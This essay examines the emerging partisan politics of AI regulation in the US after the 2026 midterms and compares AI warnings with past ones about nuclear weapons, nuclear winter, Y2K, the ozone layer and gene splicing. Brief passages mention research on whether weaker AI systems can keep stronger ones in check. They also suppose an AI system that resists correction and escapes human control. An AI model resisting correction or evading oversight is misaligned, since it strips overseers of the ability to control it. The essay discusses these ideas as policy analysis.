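Climate change became polarised after one party's leaders made it their cause and the other party's leaders rejected it. Since the midterms, something similar has started to happen with AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, said the party's first priority should be a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive Democrats in the House, agreed. Trump answered that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Merkley and Stecula's study suggests Republicans will notice the enthusiasm of Democrats like Ansari as well as Trump's opposition.

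Elections are also changing which politicians speak for each party, as in Carmines and Stimson's account of race. Public First supported candidates from both parties. Its Democrats won, including Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, but most of its Republicans lost. Wiener and Rutinel will probably be prominent on AI in the House. The Republicans lost because 2026 was a bad year for their party in general, not because Republican voters punished candidates for caring about AI, but their losses still mean that more of the politicians who speak for the cause are Democrats.

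Voters also seem to link AI with party. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research centre, points out that in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi, people who told pollsters that AI and data centres had mattered to their vote were more likely to support the Democrat. Some of them may have decided to vote for the Democrat before settling on AI as a reason.

The differences from climate change are also large. Opposition to data centres came from the public before it came from politicians. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* notes that the opposition surprised both parties. *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) found that, as late as 19 September, neither party was willing to use the public's distrust of AI companies. Zaller's theory does not easily explain a movement that started without leaders. It better explains what comes next, because people who already dislike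 a data centre can still take cues from leaders about what to blame and what to do.

Prominent Republicans still signal support for regulation. After the election, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri became the most senior Republican to back a national moratorium on data centres, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*. Blackburn and John Kennedy of Louisiana have also pushed for action on AI. Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, accepted Leading the Future's help and then endorsed the kind of state rules its donors oppose. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the slogan "beat China" had not worked where the party needed it.

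The Democrats are just as divided, which makes it hard for voters to follow the party's lead on AI. A party insider told Irwin, Hashim and Ford, in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (2026), "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." They describe progressives who want moratoriums and taxes to protect workers, and business-friendly members who would rather bargain with developers and slow AI down than ban anything. Others want to start with modest rules on disclosure or children, or follow the AI safety lobby's requests for independent audits.

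Financial and local interests also differ from those in the climate debate. Limits on emissions hurt almost all coal and oil companies, and the towns that depended on them. AI companies disagree about regulation, and many places where data centres would be built, including conservative ones, want fewer data centres. A Republican congressman can oppose an AI company and please his district, but one from West Virginia could seldom do that by opposing a coal company.

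AI politics in late 2026 therefore resembles climate politics in about 1998 more than climate politics today. The national leaders of the two parties have taken opposite sides, but their colleagues in Congress have not yet divided along party lines, and most Republican voters have not adopted Trump's view. The next two years should produce better evidence. If the parties are moving apart in the way Zaller described, the gap will appear first among people who follow politics closely. If Republican senators who supported AI rules in 2025 begin to lose primaries or change their minds, issue evolution is under way.

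### Should advocates avoid taking a side?

People who campaign on AI risk disagree about how hard to try to keep it from becoming a party issue. Public First was set up to get both parties to treat the issue as their own, and the strongest argument for its approach is the number of votes a law needs. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* says Democrats will have 56 of 100 senators and at least 250 of 435 members of the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a law on AI needs at least four Republicans. Overriding Trump's veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House, including 11 Republican senators and about 40 House Republicans even if every Democrat votes in favour. Control of Congress may also change again within two years, and a new president can quickly undo what only one party supported, as happened with Biden's order.

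Climate campaigners appealed to everyone's interest in a habitable planet, but their cause still became partisan. Some advocates who want to keep AI risk out of party politics conclude from this that they should avoid commenting on unrelated questions such as immigration or housing, because each opinion gives somebody a reason to distrust them on AI. They also worry about being associated with people who work on bias in AI, since many conservatives regard that work as a left-wing cause.

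In *The devil you know*, Leicht argues that the AI safety movement has already made hasty alliances. He finds it odd that David Sacks and his allies so often attack AI safety advocates, who are among their least left-wing and most pro-technology opponents. He attributes this partly to the advocates having hardly anyone in the Republican party to defend them. In *The flood*, he warns that money could make this worse. He thinks donations could keep the 2028 primaries from becoming a contest of crude populism, but that a narrow and visible stream of them would provoke opponents and might even scare candidates away from the subject.

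The other side replies that many important American laws began as one party's project. A party that adopts a cause brings it staff, votes and the power to set the agenda. From January, Democrats can hold hearings, which a president cannot veto, and make AI executives testify under oath. Advocates who refuse to work closely with Democrats for fear of looking partisan could waste their best opportunity so far. Some on the left add that trying to please both parties led safety researchers to trust companies and governments that were racing to build the technology.

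People who warn about AI risk may be unable to keep the issue nonpartisan. Biden's executive order on AI was largely technocratic, and Republicans still promised to repeal it. In *The current AI strategic landscape*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good), the author writes that "if this becomes a left v right issue we're in a lot of trouble" and thinks such a split is almost inevitable. The author suggests ways to interest conservatives but refuses to pretend to be one.

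The two strategies conflict less over modest laws than over drastic ones. Wiblin thinks whistleblower protection, mandatory accident reporting and tighter chip export controls could win large majorities in both parties. Advocates can work with Democrats on hearings and with Republicans like Hawley on such bills. A ban on superintelligence, or a legal limit on the speed of development, would need far more Republican support than it has now. Wiblin expects that passing either would take another shock at least as great as the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation. Such a shock could change Republicans' minds faster than any choice of allies.

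## What warnings about nuclear weapons got right and wrong

The one-sentence statement of 2023 put the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war, and both sides of the AI debate cite the history of the bomb. Some point to scientists who saw a danger years before any government did, and others to predictions of doom that never came true. Both have a point, because physicists gave several separate warnings: that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, that countries would race to build bombs and then use them, and that smoke from burning cities might chill the planet.

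### Setting fire to the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out how an atomic bomb might behave. Such a bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Edward Teller was already more interested in fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which takes enormous heat. He asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause another, the reaction would spread around the world.

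Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, who had worked out how fusion powers the sun, checked Teller's idea. In an interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), Bethe recalls finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and says that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

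Bethe looked at whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react. Each has seven protons, so they repel each other 49 times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei would at the same distance, and only very violent collisions overcome that. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out a fuller calculation in August 1946 in a secret report, LA-602. They compared two rates:

1. Energy gained. Hot nitrogen nuclei collide and fuse, and the fragments heat the surrounding air. The hotter the air, the more often this happens.
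2. Energy lost. The nuclei share their energy with electrons, which give off X-rays when they swerve past a nucleus. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes and does not heat the air next to the fire.

The fire can grow only if it gains energy faster than it loses it. Where the three physicists were unsure, they made the more dangerous assumption, for example that nitrogen nuclei fused every time they touched. Even with these assumptions, the loss exceeded the gain at every temperature. The margin was narrowest just above 100 billion degrees, where the air would lose about 1.6 units of energy for every unit it gained. The air would therefore cool, and because the margin was wider at lower temperatures, it would then cool even faster until the reaction died out.

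Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that only bombs far larger than any then being considered could produce such temperatures. Even then, X-rays escaping a large ball of hot air would collide with electrons, the kind of collision Compton had won his Nobel Prize for studying, and carry away more of the electrons' energy.

The report, LA-602, came 13 months after the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945. The physicists had done earlier calculations, but Teller admitted to Enrico Fermi that October that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because they had been extrapolating further from known facts. LA-602 ends with a call for more work. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory ruled out a runaway reaction in either the air or the sea. They calculated that igniting even an ocean with 20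 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the real one would take a bomb of 20 million megatons. A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.

The often-repeated claim that Compton put the odds of disaster at "three in a million" comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton would let the project continue only if the odds were lower than that. Horgan instead reports a calculated probability of slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He was surely right that the number didn't come from the physics. An energy balance gives a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, so a probability could only describe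 the chance that the physicists had made a mistake.

Weapons scientists sometimes made mistakes. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that its designers expected to yield four to six megatons. It yielded about fourteen, according to *Experiment in Annihilation*. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would take little part in the reaction. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. An error that large would have exceeded LA-602's margin of 1.6 if LA-602 had not already deliberately overstated the danger.

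Teller's worry was a false alarm, but it wasn't alarmist. He asked a question that nobody had yet answered, and he accepted the answer.

### Szilard and the chain reaction

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to London, read this in The Times. By his own account, he was waiting to cross a street when he saw how Rutherford could be wrong. A neutron has no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two would produce four, and so on. In uranium, about 80 doublings would split nearly a kilogram in roughly a millionth of a second.

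Rutherford was right that the experiments of his day used far more energy than they released, but he wrongly assumed that nobody would find another method.

Szilard's warning was correct, but he nearly gave up on the idea behind it. He patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 without knowing which element would sustain one, and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After years of failed experiments, he wrote to the Admiralty in December 1938 that it no longer needed to keep the patent. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium splits, and Szilard soon cabled London to disregard his letter. Herbert Anderson, who worked on the first reactor, credits Szilard with inventing the chain reaction eight years before Fermi produced one in 1942.

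Early in 1939 Szilard tried to persuade other physicists to stop publishing their results. Fermi objected that a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility". The physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". In 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a similar figure for AI.

The attempt at secrecy worked only in part. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway that spring, and within weeks German physicists had alerted their government. American scientists began withholding papers in 1940. One withheld paper showed that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists had rejected graphite after testing an impure sample and relied on scarce heavy water. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Americans had stopped publishing on fission, and he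 wrote to Stalin that they must be building a bomb.

Szilard also helped to create the danger he feared. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb, and the American project that built the first one grew out of that warning. Their fear was reasonable on the evidence of 1939, but Germany never came close to building a bomb. Some founders of AI companies have used the same reasoning, arguing that careful people should build a dangerous technology before careless ones do.

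### The arms race and the war that did not come

On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the Trinity test, seven Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, including Leo Szilard and their chairman, James Franck, signed a secret report to the government. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not stay safe by keeping its discoveries secret, because foreign physicists already knew the basic facts. It also argued that the United States could not control the world's uranium supply, since the Soviet Union was too large to have none. A bigger stockpile would not protect the country either, according to the report, because an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first.

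The scientists wanted the government to show the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan. They thought a surprise attack would make other countries too suspicious to agree on international control. Officials were so angry that they inked over some sentences. The scientists had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a German rocket, and a censor changed "million" to "thousand". The government rejected the advice and bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

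Their forecasts were specific enough to check:

| Forecast in June 1945 | What happened |
|---|---|
| An arms race will start no later than "the morning after" the first demonstration | Stalin ordered an all-out programme two weeks after Hiroshima |
| Other nations may need three or four years to overcome the American head start | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Trinity |
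| They may need eight to ten years to draw even | By 1955 the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs, but the United States had over ten times as many nuclear weapons |
| Within ten years a bomb weighing under a ton could destroy more than five square miles of a city | The United States had one by 1952 |
| The race is likely to lead to war | No nuclear war so far |

This is an impressive record, especially since many officials expected an American monopoly to last much longer. The Soviet test came when Franck's committee had expected it, but William Laurence, the journalist the government had chosen to report on the bomb project, wrote in about 1950 that it had come "at least three years ahead of time".

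The forecast of nuclear war was wrong, and later forecasts were more confident. In 1946 a group of scientists and generals published *One World or None*, which Time's *World War III Preview* called a "calm, hair-raising warning of swiftly approaching disaster". In 1960 the novelist and former physicist C. P. Snow said that unless countries agreed to restrict nuclear weapons, it was a "certainty" that some of the bombs would go off within ten years. The great powers banned above-ground tests in 1963 but continued the arms race, yet there was no nuclear attack in those ten years.

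How wrong these people were depends on the probability they had in mind. If the chance of nuclear war had been 10% a year since the Soviet test of 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been about 0.03%. At 1% a year, it would have been 46%. The absence of nuclear war is strong evidence against Snow's certainty that it would happen, but very weak evidence against a danger of 1% a year, even before allowing for the fact that only survivors can look back at such a record.

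Historians have also documented times when a war might have started by mistake. The Saturday Evening Post's *The Grim Truth about Nuclear War* (2018) describes the earliest incident in this table, and the others are among the best known.

| Date | What went wrong | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| December 1950 | The White House heard that 40 unidentified planes were about to attack the northeastern United States | There was one plane, an American C-47. Word came while officials were still pulling at the jammed door of the bomb shelter |
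| October 1962 | During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo | By some accounts, an officer named Vasily Arkhipov talked the captain out of firing it |
| November 1979 | A training program made a large Soviet missile attack appear on American warning screens | Radar and satellites showed no missiles |
| September 1983 | A Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm |
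| January 1995 | Russian radar operators picked up a Norwegian research rocket, and officers alerted President Yeltsin | They saw that it was heading away from Russia |

Some of these incidents were more dangerous than others. In 1950 the Soviet Union had few bombs, and the Americans had hours to find out what was happening. Petrov's superiors would also have had to believe the warning before anyone fired. But the incidents show that the danger was real, though the atomic scientists mostly misjudged how it would arise. Franck's committee feared a planned surprise attack with bombs that agents had hidden in American cities, but most of the known close calls began with a faulty or misread warning.

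### Cry-babies and dupes

Politicians and journalists accused atomic scientists of much the same things people now accuse AI researchers of. In *We Are Not Helpless in Attack*, Laurence complained that "some of the more articulate atomic scientists" had frightened the world into thinking there was no defence against the bomb. President Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after Oppenheimer told him he felt he had blood on his hands. In 1948 a congressional committee that hunted communists described Edward Condon, a contributor to *One World or None*, as one of the weakest links in atomic security. Teller and the physicist Albert Latter argued against alarm in *Our Nuclear Future* in 1958. They wrote that in a scientific age most past terrors had turned out to be "senseless chimeras", but made an exception for what people might do to each other.

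In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance. The official grounds were his associations and his character, but his accusers also cited his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. He had argued in 1949 that building it would speed up the arms race.

In 1946 the scientists helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under civilian rather than military control. They failed to get international control, which they cared about most, because the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for it that same year.

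By the early 1980s the arms race had produced tens of thousands of warheads, and a mass movement asked both superpowers to freeze their arsenals. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and that November voters approved freeze proposals in eight of the nine states where they were on the ballot. President Reagan said people "who want the weakening of America" had inspired the campaign and were manipulating sincere citizens. The FBI found that the Soviet Union had tried to influence the movement but did not control it.

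The freeze was politicised, but it had some Republican support. The House of Representatives passed a weakened version in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, with about 60 Republicans in favour. The Senate never passed it, and Reagan won a second term by a landslide. But in 1987 he negotiated a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that abolished a whole class of missiles, and the world's stock of warheads has since fallen from about 70,000 to about 12,000. Some historians credit the protesters for these cuts and others credit Reagan's military build-up, but Gorbachev would probably have wanted cuts anyway because the Soviet economy was failing.

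### Nuclear winter

During the freeze campaign, scientists also warned of a new danger. In December 1983, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan (TTAPS, from their initials) published *Nuclear winter* in the journal Science. They had adapted models of volcanic eruptions to nuclear war. Bombs would set cities on fire, and soot from the fires would block sunlight for weeks or months. They calculated that in a war of several thousand megatons, smoke and dust would circle the Earth within two weeks, cut light to a few per cent of normal and bring land temperatures down to between −15 and −25 °C.

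They also found that 100 megatons on major city centres might be enough to cause months of frost. The smoke would have an average optical depth above 2, so less than 14% of direct sunlight would get through (e⁻² ≈ 0.135).

The 1983 model of nuclear winter was greatly simplified, using average sunlight for the whole year and treating land and sea separately, so winds could not carry the ocean's warmth inland. Later models included this effect and gave milder results. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider judged the most apocalyptic version of nuclear winter extremely unlikely, and people began to talk about a "nuclear autumn".

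In 1990 Turco, Toon and the other TTAPS scientists revised their work in *Climate and Smoke*. They used smaller estimates of some fuels. Their figure for the timber in buildings, for example, was between a third and a half of the earliest estimates. But they now expected burning cities to turn five or six times as much of their fuel into soot, and rain to wash out 10 to 25% of the soot at the start, down from 25 to 50%. These changes partly cancelled out. They now estimated that a full-scale war in midsummer would cool land in northern mid-latitudes by an average of 10 to 20 °C, and by up to 35 °C in some places.

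*The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a hostile blog post, contrasts the −25 °C estimated in 1983 with a later single-digit estimate by the climate scientist Alan Robock. But −25 °C is a temperature on land, while Robock's figure is a drop in temperature averaged over the whole globe, including the oceans, which cool slowly. In 2007 Robock and two colleagues estimated that a full-scale war would cool the globe by 7 to 8 °C, with drops of more than 20 °C over much of North America and more than 30 °C over much of Eurasia. Estimates of the cooling did fall after 1983, but by much less than the blog post's comparison suggests.

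The criticism of how Sagan presented the theory is stronger. He and his colleagues launched it at a conference weeks before the Science paper came out. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) quotes someone involved in the publicity who thought the American invasion of Grenada had helped, because reporters could not cover it properly and needed another story. In Foreign Affairs, Sagan (1983) used the results to argue for cutting arsenals to a small percentage of their size, and raised the possibility of human extinction. He also wrote there that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than others. Russell Seitz (1986) quoted that sentence against him in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* and declared the theory dead.

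George Rathjens of MIT called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public in my memory". Carl Sagan's warning of human extinction was probably alarmist by the definition used for AI warnings, since a simplified model could not support it. The narrower claim, that a large war could cause famine in countries that had not been bombed, was not alarmist.

Sagan made a related prediction that failed, and he later listed it among his mistakes. In January 1991 he warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait could disrupt farming across much of southern Asia. Iraqi troops lit hundreds of wells, but the smoke stayed low and the effects were regional. By contrast, Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* cites satellite data showing that smoke from the 2017 forest fires in Canada absorbed sunlight, warmed the air around it and climbed through the stratosphere, where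 no rain could wash it out.

Scientists still disagree mainly about whether soot would rise that high. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that little soot would reach the stratosphere, so the climate would hardly change. Robock and his colleagues objected that the simulated fires burned in a suburb with too little fuel to start a firestorm. A 2022 study assumed that the soot does reach the stratosphere, and estimated that hunger could kill more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia.

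The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) did not settle what those effects would be. Its committee did no new modelling and found large uncertainties at every step, above all in how cities would burn and how societies would respond. It criticised earlier studies for assuming tens of thousands of large warheads, or the use of an entire arsenal, and proposed scenarios of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads. The report is neither a debunking nor a warning, though members of the public might read it as either.

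*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) shows how closely scientists' opinions on that question have followed their employers. University scientists have tended to predict severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have tended to stress the uncertainty. One of the latter, Teller, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Severe cooling would make a first strike suicidal even if the enemy never fired back, which would weaken the case for some of the weapons the laboratories design. Ross is not neutral either, since he wrote for a magazine that favours arms control. A United Nations panel is due to report on the subject in 2027.

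### How far the comparison with AI goes

Supporters of stricter AI rules use the nuclear analogy, and President Trump has used it too. In November 2025 he launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in science, with an order that called the effort comparable in urgency to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Ten months later he called the danger from AI a hoax. The analogy can support either a race or a treaty, so it matters which features the two technologies share.

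One difference from AI is that physicists could calculate the risk. In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, urged AI companies to follow Compton's example and estimate the probability that a very advanced AI escapes human control, which he called the "Compton constant". Compton's estimate is an awkward model because it may be a journalist's misunderstanding.

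Tegmark and three students had tried to measure something related by testing how often a weaker AI system could keep a stronger one in check in four kinds of game. When the systems were 400 points apart on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, the weaker one succeeded in 52% of debates and less than 14% of the time in the other three games. In chess, a player rated 400 points lower could expect to score about 9%. The research is useful, but nobody knows how well such games represent real attempts to control an AI. No known equation connects the way engineers train an AI system to the goals it ends up with.

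A sceptic can reasonably say that the argument for AI risk has less support than LA-602 had, because no one has done a comparable calculation. But without that calculation, the sceptic also loses the best precedent for dismissing the risk. Bethe could dismiss Teller's fear because he could show that a bomb would not start a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere, and no one has shown the equivalent for AI. Nuclear winter is a closer match, because it too depends on a series of uncertain steps and nobody can safely run the full experiment.

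The bomb's power was also beyond dispute after August 1945, and Franck's committee was writing about a device that its colleagues were about to test. Superintelligence is still a projection, so the AI debate is closer to Szilard's position in the 1930s, when the idea was sound but the essential discovery, fission, had not been made.

The danger also comes from a different source. A nuclear weapon has no goal, so people can reduce the risk by influencing the few leaders who might use it. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the company Scale AI, proposed a similar kind of deterrence for AI. Any country that tried to dominate the others with superintelligence could expect them to sabotage its project. This might restrain governments, but it would not restrain an AI system that already resists correction, because the threat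 is aimed at the system's owners. The nearest nuclear equivalent to a danger from the system itself is the false warnings of 1979 and 1983, which people kept from escalating because they had time to doubt them.

People disagree most about verification. Franck's committee thought a treaty on paper would not be enough, and suggested that inspectors account for every pound of uranium. In a 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a similar approach for AI, with an international agreement that would bar anyone from owning more than eight of the most advanced chips without monitoring. Even David Sacks gave their idea some support in June 2025, when he argued that buyers abroad could not easily smuggle AI chips because the server racks weigh two tons and inspectors can count them.

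Counting chips is easier than finding out what they are used for, though. Enriched uranium is dangerous in anyone's hands, while the same chips can train a dangerous model or recommend films. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the nuclear model for AI partly for this reason. They argued in 2025 that the knowledge needed to build capable AI is already too widespread for non-proliferation to work, and that enforcing it would concentrate power in a few companies. Franck's committee likewise said that the basic physics of the bomb was too widely known to contain, but it could still propose controlling the uranium. Controls on AI would have to rely on chips instead, and better methods keep reducing the number a developer needs.

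Commercial use makes restraint harder still. No company sold atomic bombs to the public, so none lost customers when warheads were limited. Franck's committee admitted that its simplest proposal, rationing uranium, would have ruled out nuclear power. AI companies make money from the systems they say might become dangerous. Dario Amodei uses different comparisons for different purposes. In January 2026 he compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, but in June he modelled his proposed rules on the certification of aircraft, which people want to keep using.

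## Which warnings about other technologies proved true

Warnings about nuclear weapons turned out very differently from one another, and so did warnings about computers, chemicals, genes and power stations. They fall into four kinds:

- false alarms, in which the danger did not exist;
- dangers averted, which were real but did much less harm than they could have because people acted;
- dangers ignored, which did great harm before people acted on the warning;
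- cases still in dispute, because the evidence does not show whether the danger was real.

A single warning can contain several claims, some true and some false, so it helps to judge them one at a time.

### The preparedness paradox

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the warning may still have been right, because people may have fixed the problem in time. Under the preparedness paradox, a danger averted by preparation looks afterwards as if it had never been real. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The hidden asymmetry in personal preparedness* complains that early action seems useful only when it partly fails, because people can then see the disaster it made less severe.

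Places that did nothing about a warning are much better evidence of whether the danger was real than places that prepared. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, and that preparation would prevent the harm nine times in ten. If a country prepares and no harm follows, that estimate should fall only to 47%. Suppose also that an unprepared country would escape a real danger just one time in ten. If no harm follows there, the estimate should fall from 50% to 9%.

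Anyone whose predicted disaster fails to arrive can use the paradox as an excuse and say that the warning prevented it, so a claim to have averted a disaster needs its own evidence. That evidence might be a fault that engineers found before it did any harm, or what happened after people relaxed a precaution. If the danger threatened the whole planet, there is no unaffected place to use for comparison, but scientists can calculate what would have happened without the precaution.

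### The millennium bug

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, arose because programmers saved scarce computer storage by writing years with two digits, such as 68 for 1968. Their programs could not tell 2000 from 1900. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) reports that in January 2000 a Berlin opera house's payroll system calculated the age of a child born in 1995 as 95 and denied the parents a family subsidy.

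People feared that many such errors would occur at the same moment, in banks, airports, power stations and water supplies. Governments and companies checked their systems and repaired or replaced them. The United States spent about $100 billion, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Thomas puts the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $500 billion, though he says the evidence is poor.

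The search turned up serious faults:

- The British defence ministry found one that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing.
- A Swedish utility set the clocks in a nuclear reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and the reactor shut down.
- Chrysler tried the same thing at a car factory in 1997. The security system would not let anyone in or out, and the time clocks that recorded working hours failed.
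- The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. Only about 83 used dates at all, and about three of those had a fault.

Thomas led the international Y2K work of the consulting firm Deloitte, so he has a reason to defend the effort. But a reactor shutting down in a test is evidence regardless of who reports it. Some faults also went uncorrected. From January 2000, software in nine British hospitals miscalculated pregnant women's dates of birth, and more than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

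The warning was far less accurate about embedded chips, the small processors in things like lifts and pumps. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2 to 3% of them to fail. Tests at the end of 1999 indicated that 0.001% would. The world had about 7 billion embedded systems in 1996, so the first estimate implied at least 140 million failures and the second about 70,000.

The Australian economist John Quiggin made fun of the Y2K scare in 1999 and predicted that almost nothing would happen, even where nobody had prepared. He concluded in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent on preparing was unproductive or at least misdirected. His main evidence, presented in *Mini Y2K on the way* (2005), is that countries that did almost nothing were unaffected. By contrast, the Senate committee predicted in March 1999 that Americans would face only "a bump in the road" and that the worst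 trouble would be abroad, according to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*.

It is right to compare countries that prepared for Y2K with those that supposedly did not, but few of the second group had really done nothing. Western governments warned travellers about Italy, for example, yet figures that Thomas quotes show that it spent $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999. That was about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. Spending per line is a rough way to adjust for how much technology a country has. Latecomers also paid less for the same work, because automated tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few cents. Some countries simply set their clocks back.

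Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports another explanation from Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee. He said many people abroad were too embarrassed to report their problems. His committee found 32 countries that had reported no incidents to an official website, although reliable news services had described many. People could have kept quiet about a faulty billing system out of embarrassment, but a national blackout would have been noticed anyway.

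Schools and small businesses in rich countries are a better comparison, because they were in the same places as the organisations that spent heavily. Quiggin points out in *Y2K*, a look back after 25 years, that many of these schools and businesses did little to prepare and had few problems. They had fewer date-dependent systems and benefited when suppliers corrected shared software, but their experience still suggests that much of the checking was unnecessary. Thomas concedes that suppliers exaggerated the threat, and that some refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock.

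Quiggin and Thomas disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Quiggin accepts that systems that relied critically on dates needed repair, and Thomas accepts that some of the alarm was salesmanship. Repairs averted the danger from date faults in large organisations, but the predicted mass failure of embedded chips was a false alarm. People still dispute how much of the spending was necessary, partly because, as Quiggin complains, hardly anyone did a serious evaluation.

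### The ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy it. CFCs are so stable that nothing near the ground breaks them down. They drift upwards for years until strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom, which then starts a cycle:

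1. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂).
2. The product meets a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine (ClO + O → Cl + O₂).

The chlorine comes out unchanged, so one atom can destroy something like 100,000 molecules of ozone before another reaction removes it.

At first, the evidence for Molina and Rowland's theory that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone came mostly from laboratories and models, and manufacturers called the theory unproven. Then in 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Molina and Rowland had expected a slow loss and had not foreseen this hole. The hole formed because ice particles in polar clouds help convert chlorine into a form that destroys ozone. In 1987 researchers flew aircraft into the hole and found that ozone dropped sharply where there was more chlorine monoxide,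 which forms when chlorine reacts with ozone.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol that September. It required them to halve CFC production, and later amendments phased it out. Every country eventually joined.

In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues modeled what would have happened to the ozone layer if CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year. In their simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065, and fair-skinned people in cities as far north as Washington could burn in about five minutes. At that rate, production would have been ten times as high in 2065 as in 1987, and people would probably have acted before then. A less extreme estimate from the United Nations Environment Programme, cited by the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), is that action on CFCs prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

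Observations, as well as such models, support the case that a danger was averted. Scientists saw the damage to the ozone layer begin and traced it to chlorine. They have since watched the chlorine decline and the ozone start to recover.

### Gene splicing

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on inserting DNA from tumour viruses.

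The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules that were stricter for experiments thought to be more dangerous. The riskier experiments required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into binding conditions for its grants.

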